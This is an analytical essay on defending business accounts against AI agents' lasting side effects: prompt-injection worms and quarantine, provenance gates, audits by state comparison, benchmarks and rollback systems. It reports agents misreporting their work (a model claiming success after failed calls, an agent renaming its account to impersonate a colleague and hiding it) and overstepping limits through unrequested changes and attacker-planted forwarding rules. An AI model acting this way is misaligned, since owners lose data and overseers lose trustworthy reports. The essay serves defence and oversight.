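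In 19 of 20 trials, an unnamed model created the job with the attacker's address despite OpenClaw's security warning. It did the same in 7 of 10 trials of a two-stage version. These trials show that a warning isn't enough, but they don't test the gate. The gate's code passes 42 software tests. In one, it blocks the attacker's job, and in another, it admits an ordinary job from the owner. The tests connect five of the ten checkpoints and use stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. Nobody has yet deployed the gate or measured how often it stops real attacks or how it affects ordinary work, though a study of both effects is planned.

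That effect could be large because everything the model has seen in the session counts as a source. After reading one stranger's email, the agent needs approval for every later action of this kind, even deleting a scheduled job. For an assistant that sorts mail, this would apply to most sessions and bring back approval fatigue. Running unrelated tasks in separate sessions would help.

### Quarantine for stored instructions

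*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) focuses on the moment when stored text returns to the model. A worm here is text that gets an agent to save it and then pass it on to other agents. Zha and Wang found 31 places in three open-source agent frameworks where stored text could return to a model. In the framework where they tested permissions, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but let it persist, while turning off file writes stopped it from persisting but let it spread. Only a minimal set of permissions, too narrow for the agent's normal work, stopped both.

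A worm needs three events in order: the agent writes untrusted text to a store, the text later returns to the model, and the model takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message or changing a permission. The proposed defence, RTW-A, breaks this sequence differently for each kind of content:

- **Fixed configuration.** The agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies. Only a signed update from an administrator can.
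- **Working files.** After untrusted text reaches a file, the runtime refuses to load it into the model while the model can still take high-risk actions. An ordinary program may check the file and return a limited result, such as "valid".
- **Task notes.** The agent gets a lease, which is permission to write for a fixed period. The notes can't contain future tool calls or changes to permissions.
- **Long-term memory.** New entries go into a quarantine store that the runtime doesn't load automatically. It promotes an entry only if its format, source, scope, level of authority and lifetime all meet preset rules. The model can propose an entry but can't promote it.
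- **Outside content.** After the model reads an untrusted email or web page, the runtime blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. This lasts until the context is cleared or something other than the model has checked the content.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the three-step sequence under these rules. The runtime blocks the worm's text from loading if it comes back from a file, and if the text is arriving from outside for the first time, the runtime blocks the high-risk action that would follow. The proof assumes that the runtime controls every relevant read and action, that labels survive between sessions, that the runtime can tell verified clean files from outside ones at the start, and that the model can't clear its own labels. It also assumes that high-risk actions are blocked, but the practical version lets a person approve them, and the guarantee no longer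 holds if someone approves the wrong one.

In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated, and they report that normal work continued. They don't say how many attempts they made, how often RTW-A wrongly blocked an action or how much delay it added, so the tests show that the design can work but not how well.

Quarantine should stop many of the planted instructions in CarryoverBench, because the format rule rejects free-form instructions about the future. The same rule would also reject a user's genuine request to "always copy Priya on Friday reports" unless the developer had provided a suitable format. False facts are harder to catch because they can fit an allowed format. A false email address for a colleague looks like any other contact entry, so blocking it depends on the rule about sources.

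Neither design does much to stop a misaligned agent. If an agent that has read only trusted content decides to save a key for later use, there is no untrusted source to trigger a provenance gate or RTW-A's restrictions. The fixed configuration and the leases would still apply, because they don't depend on what led the agent to save the key.

### Checking whether an action can be undone

Another approach ignores the source of an action and asks whether anyone could reverse it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have a person write down, for each tool, which other tool undoes its effect and how completely. Before each call that would change something, a program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1:

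- an exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in that entry
- a partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee
- an irreversible action, or one with an outside side effect, scores 0

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a remedy with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so POLAR would block the call.

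The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the stronger models often did worse, and one lost 0.24 points on the shop tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may have wanted. In a separate airline test, a version that blocked nearly every change gained about as much as the full system (0.087 against 0.080 points). The benefit may come from blocking more actions, and the scores don't measure prevented harm.

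A forwarding rule's score depends heavily on the person who writes the entries. Deleting the rule reverses its creation, which suggests a score near 1, but nobody can recall the invoices it has already sent. If that person records the sent invoices as an outside side effect, the score is 0 and the manager can't forward invoices to her bookkeeper either. Reversibility may be more useful as information for the person deciding whether to allow an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing it in permission prompts.

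### When the user wants the automation to last

People often use agents to set up lasting automation. OpenAI's *Scale your team with workspace agents* advertises scheduled agents under the heading "Work that runs itself". A control that treated every lasting object as a threat would block the Monday summary, the only thing the manager asked for. If she had to approve every object instead, she would get used to clicking "approve" without checking.

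Both problems are smaller if the company decides most cases in advance. In the invoice example, it could ban external forwarding, ban saving keys in shared notes, and make test webhooks expire after 14 days. The manager would then only have to approve the weekly job and the OAuth grant it needs. She could approve both on one screen that shows what the job reads, where it sends the summary and when it ends. An end date a year away would be reasonable for a summary that goes only to her.

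Some evidence suggests that people look harder at a request of this kind. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But they may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they see a security risk. A better test would hide an unwanted forwarding rule in a plan for a weekly report and count how many people noticed it.

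## Auditing the state that agents create

Someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time can't see how an action will combine with others, or what it will do in a month. The automation that saved invoices to a folder and the accountant's permission to read that folder were each harmless until both existed at once. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, attributes the problem to authorisation software that checks whether one account may perform one action on one resource, without taking earlier actions into account. Tallam proposes a check that also uses the session's history, so that an agent that has read a confidential file can no longer send mail outside the company. Tallam has measured the decision software but has not yet tested a full system with live agents.

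Even a check that tracks the whole session would miss a share created in March that becomes harmful because of an automation added in June. It would also miss changes to something an object depends on, such as a stranger taking over the address a webhook points to. Finding these problems requires repeated audits of the whole account.

### The audit as an algorithm

The core of the audit is a state comparison, which lists what differs between two inventories of an account, taken before and after a session. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this method to score agents in replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. A live account needs a few more steps:

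1. **Take an inventory before the session.** List every rule, job, webhook, grant, key, share and delegation, along with the agent's own memory and schedule. Save each object's identifier, owner, trigger, destination and permissions.
2. **Record each creation.** Whenever the agent creates or changes an object, the software that runs the agent writes a provenance record. This links the object to the session, the user's request and the identity the agent used, and lists the outside content the agent had read by then.
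3. **Take the inventory again** when the session ends.
4. **Compare the two.** Added objects are only in the later inventory, removed objects are only in the earlier one, and changed objects have the same identifier but different details.
5. **Match every difference** to the request and to the log.
6. **Sort the objects** into asked for, needed, left over and unexplained.
7. **Repeat later**, because a job can create new objects after the session.

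The inventory has to include details because an agent can redirect an existing forwarding rule without changing the number of rules. Step 5 can use a strict standard that Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world invariant. Every change must either match something the task called for or affect only fields that the task tells the scorer to ignore, such as a "last updated" time. Any other change counts as a side effect. An auditor who adopts this standard treats an object as unexplained until someone finds a reason for it.

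The log and the comparison catch different things. If an agent creates a forwarding rule and deletes it ten minutes later, the log would show the rule but neither inventory would, although the rule may have forwarded mail in between. The comparison finds objects that the agent created in ways the logging software didn't cover.

Pysklo and colleagues start every run in a fresh copy of the services, so every difference between the state before and after the run comes from the agent. In a live account, the manager might add a filing rule of her own while the agent is working, and an auditor can tell her change from the agent's only by checking the log. When many sessions overlap, taking one inventory a day and keeping good records of where each change came from is more practical than taking two inventories per session.

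The timing of the inventory also matters. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that reset its database to work out the correct answer and never restored the agent's version. A program that read the database after the session therefore graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) notes that some benchmarks' documentation doesn't specify what happens to programs still running when scoring begins.

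In business software, some of that unfinished work is deliberate. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test tasks in which the agent registers a new scheduled job that keeps leaking data after the conversation ends. An inventory taken at the end of the session would list the job but not what it creates later. It makes sense to repeat the inventory after each new job has run once, and then at regular intervals. Anything a job creates should carry the ID of the session that created the job.

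### The audit of the invoice example

The manager asked for a summary of unpaid invoices every Monday. After the session, the comparison shows five differences.

| Difference | Match in the request | Match in the session's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weekly job | Yes | The agent created it as the last step | Asked for |
| New OAuth grant | Not mentioned, but the job fails without it | The agent requested it for the job | Needed |
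| New webhook | None | The agent ran one test and then chose a weekly job | Left over |
| Shared note that now contains an access key | None | The agent saved the key for a later step | Left over |
| New forwarding rule | None | The agent created it just after reading an email | Unexplained |

The question of whether something is needed applies to its permissions as well as to the object itself. The job only reads the accounting system, so if its grant also lets it edit invoices, that extra permission is unexplained.

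The access key is the easiest of the five to miss. The accounting system's list of keys will show a new key the agent created, but it won't show that the agent copied an existing key into a note. The inventory therefore has to include a search for credentials everywhere the agent could write text.

Whether an object counts as "left over" or "unexplained" depends partly on the agent's stated reasons, and a misaligned agent could make up an innocent-sounding one. Both the key and the rule have to be removed whatever the reason, but an unexplained object also calls for an investigation. Here, the investigation would start with the email the agent had just read and check whether other employees' agents had read it too.

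The following Monday, the auditor takes another inventory. The job has run once and sent its summary, as expected. If it had also shared the summary with an outside address, the inventory would list that share as a new object, with a provenance record tracing it through the job to the original session.

### Why the inventory must come from the provider

Agents often make mistakes when asked to list what they created, even without any intent to deceive, so an audit can't rely on such a list, although asking for one would be much easier. In one of the tests by Pysklo and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise files in Box. It tried the wrong functions, got empty responses and reported success.

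*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for some information. The agent was signed in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody changed the account's name back. The agent's reports mentioned the delay but not the renamed account, which a list of accounts from the chat service would have shown.

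Researchers studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Claude annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that agents audit their own work poorly.

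A hijacked agent's account of what it did is even less reliable, since the attacker can tell it to hide its actions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) raises the same problem with ordinary audit logs, since the party that writes, stores and displays them is often the one whose behaviour they describe. The provenance records in step 2 come from the company's own software, so they should go to storage that the agent can't edit.

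The provider's inventory also omits some items, such as the hidden mail rules described earlier. MITRE recommends auditing forwarding rules regularly and notes that a specialised tool can inspect the mailbox's underlying database for altered rules. The provider's log may also record the creation of a rule that no longer appears in the list.

### Whether the log names the agent

If an agent signs in as the manager, nobody can use later logs to distinguish its actions from hers, according to *Five Primitives*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this kind of problem an attribution gap, where a service has authenticated a call but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

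For agents that have their own identity, Microsoft's agent management system, Agent 365, starts auditing automatically when a company creates an agent instance. Microsoft tells administrators to audit the instance "as you would a user", and the log covers the agent's interactions with people, tools and other agents. Sensitivity labels aren't a reliable way to find the agent's riskiest files, because new content from these agents doesn't inherit its source files' labels, so a summary of a confidential document would have no "confidential" label.

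Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID in China describes new audit fields for the type, application and blueprint of the agent that performed an action. Agents can sign in with a user's delegated permissions or with their own, so their sign-ins may be spread across four kinds of log. The "Is Agent" filter helps to find them. Records of conversations with Copilot and other AI applications can also contain an agent's identifier, name and version, according to Microsoft. But the creation of a mail rule is a separate event, so an auditor may have to match it to the conversation by user and time.

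Audit coverage also varies by type of agent. In *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, Asböck tested Microsoft's audit system by changing agent settings. The log recorded that he had blocked an agent and turned off third-party agents, but it recorded nothing about Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even when he had blocked them.

No single log is enough to audit an agent that works across company boundaries. As *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains, the affected service sees the actions and the accounts but can't tell which session or customer was behind them. The company that provides the model can link a session to a customer, but it can't efficiently find the right session from an outside report. OpenAI and Hugging Face had this difficulty in July 2026, when each was investigating half of the same incident. Including a session identifier in every provenance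 record would solve the problem within one company, but not between companies.

### How long logs last and what they omit

Google keeps most Workspace logs for six months, including those for Gmail, Drive, OAuth tokens and Workspace Studio. Administrators can't change that period or delete entries, so an agent with administrator rights can't use those rights to delete the record of its actions from these logs. Google's email log search goes back only 30 days.

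For customers with its premium audit service, Microsoft keeps Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra records for one year and other records for 180 days by default. These customers can set policies that extend these periods to as much as ten years.

A forwarding rule has no such time limit. If an agent creates one in January and an auditor finds it in August, Google Workspace will no longer have the record of its creation, which is the best clue to the session responsible. Companies can avoid this by copying the logs to their own storage. Google made Gmail's log available to programs through its reporting interface (*Updates to Gmail log events*, 2025) and later added 13 more kinds of log, including the one for tasks (Google, 2025).

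Log entries can also arrive late. Most Google entries appear within minutes, but token events take a couple of hours, and reports on outside applications and shares take one to three days. An auditor who compares inventories right after the session may find a new OAuth grant with no log entry, and should wait before calling it unexplained. Google also warns that "in rare cases, events might not be reported."

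Microsoft turns on mailbox auditing by default and chooses which actions to record for owners, delegates and administrators. An agent working through the manager's account counts as the owner. An older Microsoft post lists seven actions recorded by default for owners, including changes to inbox rules, folder permissions and calendar delegation, so the log should contain the forwarding rule.

Auditing other activity requires extra settings. Tenable's *6.1.2 (L1) Ensure mailbox audit actions are configured*, a security checklist, adds three owner actions to the defaults: creating an item, moving one and signing in to the mailbox. It also warns that the organisation's default doesn't apply to some mailboxes, including resource mailboxes, which companies use to book things like meeting rooms. Administrators must turn on auditing for each of these separately. An agent that manages room bookings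 could therefore change a mailbox that nobody is auditing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Mailbox auditing* takes the simplest approach and selects every available action.

If the accounting system belongs to someone else, neither company's log will show the test webhook or the access key. An auditor would have to use that system's own log, if it has one. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes questions for any audit system, including which actions it records, who is responsible for those actions and what happens when logs are missing. It finds that the tools developers use to observe agents don't address responsibility or protect records from tampering.

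### What state-based benchmarks have found

Several benchmarks measure how often agents make changes that nobody asked for. An agent fails an Agent-Diff task if it makes any such change. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) runs agents in imitations of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, and compares the databases before and after each run. Its safety tasks penalise harmful actions, such as giving an outsider access to a confidential file. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims, and checks the final database for wrong, missing or extra changes.

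*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers email, calendars and support tickets. Its scoring program replays every change the agent made and compares each one with a list of permitted changes, so it also catches changes that the agent later reversed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks completed | Unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Diff | 224 | 29–76%, depending on the model | Count as failures, with no separate rate |
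| ClawsBench | 44 | 39–64% with full instructions | Unsafe actions at a rate of 7–33% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | 507 | 66.5% for the best model on one attempt | Wrong changes were the main problem in 10.3% of failures on average |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 | 89.2% on average | 15.2% of runs |

In the last benchmark, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also made an unauthorised change. But this figure includes 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, on which the agent was supposed to ask a question first. On those tasks, there was no goal the agent could fail to achieve, and any change counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs made an unauthorised change. This is the better estimate of how often a user would see a finished job and not realise that something else had changed.

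In a typical case, an agent is asked to answer a client's complaint about a slow service. It replies to the client but also adds an unrequested comment to an internal ticket about the same problem. Four of the eleven models did this. The comment is probably harmless, but in about half of the runs with an unauthorised change, people outside the organisation could see at least one such change.

Choosing a model by its success rate wouldn't do much to prevent unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. ClawsBench also found no consistent relationship between success and safety among its top five models. Both benchmarks tested models that companies have since replaced, so the rates for newer models may differ.

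Unwanted changes were about twice as common when the task involved linked records or several tools as when the item stood alone. The invoice example is one of the riskier tasks, since it involves a mailbox, accounting system, notes and automation service. Telling three of the models to ask before making any outside or unexpected change cut violations by 52–71% on a harder set of tasks. But unauthorised changes still occurred in 5–12% of runs, and the share of completed tasks fell by 13–17 percentage points.

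*InfraBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring what agents leave behind. It has agents repair computer infrastructure, then checks whether the repair works, whether it lasts and whether the agent cleaned up. Agents passed 91.5% of the function checks and 80.9% of the durability checks, but only 38.9% of the clean-up checks. All the clean-up checks come from two tasks, so the 38.9% is not a general rate.

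None of these figures measures how often configuration side effects occur. The tools in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, for instance, can send messages and cancel meetings but can't create a mail rule or a credential. A benchmark could measure these side effects with the same method if its inventory included settings.

### Spot checks and false alarms

A company with thousands of objects may decide to review a random 10% of them each week. The chance that a given object escapes every check is:

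chance of missing it = (1 − share checked)^weeks = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

The forwarding rule would therefore have a 43% chance of going unchecked for eight weeks and about a 6% chance for half a year, if each week's sample is independent and the reviewer recognises the rule on sight.

Reviewing the objects in rotation is better than random sampling for the same amount of work. If the company divides them into ten groups and checks one group a week, the chance of missing the rule for eight weeks falls to 20%, and the company will have checked every object after ten weeks. Neither method suits objects that expire after 14 days. With a random 10% sample each week, 81% of those would expire unchecked. It makes more sense to do a weekly check of every object that sends data outside the company and to sample the rest.

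Software can examine every object, but false alarms then become a problem. Take the 1,400 objects from the earlier example of automatic expiry, and suppose that outsiders planted two of them. A detector flags 95% of planted objects and 2% of harmless ones:

true alarms = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

false alarms = 1,398 × 0.02 ≈ 28

Harmless objects outnumber planted ones by 699 to 1, so only about one alarm in 16 is real, even though the detector is right about 98% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14%.

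Thirty alarms are still a reasonable amount of work, taking five hours at ten minutes each. Because the company creates 100 objects a day, about two alarms arrive each day. The software has to record which objects reviewers have already cleared, or every scan will flag the same 28 again. The greater danger is that reviewers who find 15 harmless objects for every planted one will start to clear them without looking, as people do with approval prompts.

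The rates in this example are invented. The 95% figure may be optimistic, because the monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested missed most attacks on one of their two agents.

### Whether code, people or a model should do the sorting

Code is the best choice for any comparison with an exact answer, such as whether a rule's destination is on the company's list or whether a job matches the plan that the manager approved. It gives the same answer every time, and persuasive text inside an object has no effect on it. But it needs a precise list of what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a list written for each task, but a real manager writes only one sentence.

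The scoring program was stricter than the human judges. Three people judged whether 106 changes were authorised, without seeing the program's results. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the program agreed with 72 of those judgements. In the other six cases, the program flagged changes that people considered authorised. An auditor can tolerate such errors, because they take time to review but don't let a planted object through.

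The other 28 changes had no clear majority, and the reviewers answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings. People can't always tell from a request and a list of changes whether the user would have wanted a particular change. The person who made the request can judge this much better. The manager knows whether the company has a bookkeeper at the address in the forwarding rule, while a security analyst would have to find out.

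A language model can read a vague request and suggest why an object might exist, which would save reviewers time. Wang, Wen and colleagues think an independent model reading the neglected evidence could have caught many of the failures they studied, but they did not test this. Pysklo and colleagues warn that models used as judges can give inconsistent verdicts and score a certain style above a correct result. An outsider could also hide instructions in the objects the model reads to sort them, such as in the name of a rule or the text of a note.

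For these reasons, a model should be able to raise an alarm but not clear one. Code would first clear the objects that match an approved plan exactly. The model would then look up the log entries for the rest and draft an explanation, using fixed fields such as the destination and trigger instead of free text where possible. A person would decide about anything still unexplained, and about every object that sends data out of the company or gives someone access to it. In the invoice example, code could clear the weekly job and its grant if the manager had approved both in advance, leaving her three objects to review.

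## Rolling back an agent's changes

The simplest way to undo a session is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the system from before the agent started. This works well on a computer that only the agent uses. It rarely works in a business account, because it would also erase changes other people have made since, and it wouldn't undo the session's effects on systems the snapshot doesn't cover.

### What a snapshot erases and what it misses

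In the invoice example, restoring the manager's mailbox to its state before the session would remove the forwarding rule. It would also remove every message that had arrived since, along with her replies. The webhook would stay in the accounting system, and the forwarded invoices would stay in the outsider's inbox.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that a remote service may offer neither snapshots nor an undo function. Restoring only the part a company controls can then create contradictions. In their example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

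Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens to other people's work. They made an edit to a text file, in some cases added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. All four versions of the file gave the same results:

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
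|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| In another paragraph | Erased the later work | Stopped and left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| On the same line | Erased the later work | Stopped and left the file alone | Stopped and left the file alone |

In a similar database test, a tool created a table and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the row too, but an auditor comparing the database with the starting inventory would have found a perfect rollback, because it looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. The tests are small and the results unsurprising, but they show the need to check both that the unwanted change is gone and that later legitimate work is still there.

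### Compensating actions and sagas

A compensating action cancels the effect of an earlier action that cannot simply be erased. For example, accountants issue a credit note instead of deleting an invoice. In the manager's mailbox, deleting the forwarding rule compensates for creating it and leaves all her mail in place.

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method on this idea, which they called a saga. It splits a long piece of work into small transactions, each of which either finishes or has no effect, and gives each one a compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the method to AI agents. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the transactions and C₁, C₂ and so on are their compensating actions, then:

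if Tⱼ fails, run Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent obtains an OAuth grant (T₁), creates a weekly job that uses it (T₂), and then fails to send a test summary (T₃). The software deletes the job (C₂) and then revokes the grant (C₁). It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If it revoked the grant first and then crashed, the weekly job would remain without the access it needs.

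An ordinary database transaction hides its unfinished work from other users, usually by locking the data, but a saga doesn't, because locking a company's invoices for hours would be impractical. People who share the account can therefore see and act on a change before the software cancels it. If a colleague has already paid a supplier because of an agent's mistaken entry, correcting the entry doesn't recover the money.

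A saga also starts to undo its work only when a step fails, and the step that created the forwarding rule succeeded. An audit or an alarm therefore has to trigger the undo, perhaps weeks later, and the company needs to have kept the undo information until then.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much a rollback can achieve depends on what the agent did. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

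- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent, so there is nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite. An agent that created a file can delete it.
- Compensable actions have no exact opposite, but a further action can lead to an acceptable result. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee or send a correction after a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions have no acceptable remedy, or only one that costs too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that nobody had backed up.

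Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that the user no longer wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action was irreversible, no algorithm can fully meet the user's new wishes. Both results follow directly from the definitions, but they mean in practice that a better model won't help. Changing the tools might help, such as by adding a cancel function to a provider's service or having a mail system hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that someone can stop them.

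A rollback can also undo only some of an agent's steps. Zhai and colleagues propose finding the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and undoing only from that point on. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as arranging travel, this worked about as well as starting again, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. However, the simulated tools came with correct labels, which real tools lack.

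Labelling tools by whether their changes can be undone is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI help, for 536 tools on 20 servers that offer tools to agents. By their count, 203 of the tools can change something, and 115 of those (57%) can make irreversible changes in their broadest use. When Sufi then reviewed a sample, again with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and another 67 were stricter than it. The disagreement was partly over whether to count the chance that an outsider had seen the change.

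Waghmare and Sufi call an action fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The third condition can fail with time. A company can withdraw a sharing link without loss if nobody has opened it, but not after a stranger has downloaded the file. An investigator therefore needs to know both what an object was and whether anyone used it.

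### Four systems that undo agents' actions

Few researchers have worked on rolling back an agent's changes. Ding and colleagues found 27 works with some form of rollback among 435. These include several kinds, and undoing effects in outside systems is rarer still.

**STRATUS.** Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud services without human help. It treats each attempted repair as a transaction:

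1. An agent records the current state and a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, during which no other agent in the system may change anything.
3. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent goes back through a list of the actions and reverses them, the latest first.

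In one worked example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the rollback returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that, between repairs, the score never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. To make the first assumption realistic, the system refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two sets of simulated cloud failures, the system's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents with each of the three models tested.

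The severity score would not work for a finance manager's account. A forwarding rule doesn't trigger an alert or break a machine, so the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the rule. A version for business software would need a different measure, such as the number of objects that nobody can explain.

SagaLLM, a system by Chang and Geng, coordinates several agents on one plan. It records the data each step changed, the agent's reasons, the compensating action, and which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the system uses those dependencies to find and cancel the related hotel and train bookings. Separate agents check the results, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own errors. They report more consistent plans than standalone models produced, but their tests used planning problems, such as getting guests to a wedding after a traffic alert, and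 don't show how well the system would undo live settings such as webhooks.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds recovery to existing agents without changing their code. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes the completed calls, starting with those that depend on others, and reports to the agent what it has undone. It looks for each undo step in the developer's settings and the tool's description, and uses a model only if neither contains one.

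On customer-service tasks whose instructions mentioned the possible failures, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97–100% of runs. Perera and colleagues then wrote three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how many runs succeeded.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
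| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with machines that fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The third problem is the closest to a clean-up, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that have already gone through. None of the four systems ever solved it with the stronger GPT-5.4.

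Three runs per problem is very few, and the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because its published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it from the descriptions in the papers. Their tests did expose a risk in SagaLLM's design, which makes a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. In one extra test without spending limits, it went through ten rounds of planning and took about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up.

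RAC has its own dangerous default, which is to treat a tool as having no side effects if it can't find an undo step for it. If the entry for "create webhook" were missing, RAC would leave the webhook in place without notifying the agent. For business software, a safer default is to treat any tool without an undo step as one that may have left something behind, and list it for a person to check.

**Planarian**, by Guo and colleagues, combines snapshots with compensation. It restores the agent's own files and running programs from a snapshot, which is safe because nobody else uses them. For remote services, a program between the agent and the service prepares the undo step before the change happens. With a database, this program copies the rows that are about to change, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. A rollback applies these records in reverse order.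 The program rejects any request it can't make undoable.

Guo and colleagues replayed an agent's requests from 50 database tasks, saving the state after each request and then rolling back. This added 3% to the total time. The test doesn't show how often people would recover from a real mistake. The prototype handles only database commands and assumes that no other customer of the service can affect the data the agent uses. It also doesn't check for a colleague's later edits, so a rollback could overwrite them.

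A simple check before each undo step would prevent most of that damage:

if the current value is the one the agent left, restore the earlier value; otherwise, ask a person

Waghmare and Sufi used a database to test an undo step that first checks for other people's changes. It restored the right row when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same one. They didn't test what happens if a colleague makes a change between the check and the undo.

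### Whether a model should devise the undo step

These systems differ in how much they leave to a model. The undo agent in STRATUS follows its list mechanically, and Planarian's undo steps come from fixed rules. According to Perera and colleagues, SagaLLM relies on a model to find each tool's compensating action and the details to pass to that action. RAC allows either approach.

An undo step registered in advance is predictable, and a person can review it before anything goes wrong. It is also safer after an agent has been hijacked, because no model has to read a record that may contain the attacker's instructions. Tallam would put the undo step in the same policy that grants the permission, so whoever lets agents create webhooks would also have to say how to remove them. Tallam accepts that this can't cover effects with no remedy and is harder when several people or agents change the same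 thing.

Registered undo steps can also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way of undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) in the version-control program Git. It worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. A registry entry that read only "reversible" would not have shown this loss. A registry also needs upkeep whenever a provider changes a tool, and it will never include every function of every service.

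A model can handle cases that nobody registered and adapt the remedy to what happened. For example, if a supplier's invoice went to a stranger, a model can write a suitable email to the supplier, which no registry would contain. But a model may also invent a remedy that doesn't work, or undo too much.

The RAC experiments don't settle whether undo steps registered by hand work better than steps a model finds itself. In most runs, a model found the steps. Perera and colleagues also ran a version with hand-registered steps on two of the three new problems. Both versions succeeded every time, but three runs each are too few to tell them apart. A better test would give the same agent registered steps in one group of runs and let it devise its own in another. It could use a benchmark like *UndoBench* (2026), which has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios in eight areas of business and scores recovery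 separately from skill at the task.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) takes a middle position on repairing failures in systems made of many small services. A model proposes each repair, choosing from seven permitted types of action. A fixed program checks the proposal's scope and looks for conflicts before anything runs. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the model may try again up to three times. The model can still choose a poor repair from the permitted types.

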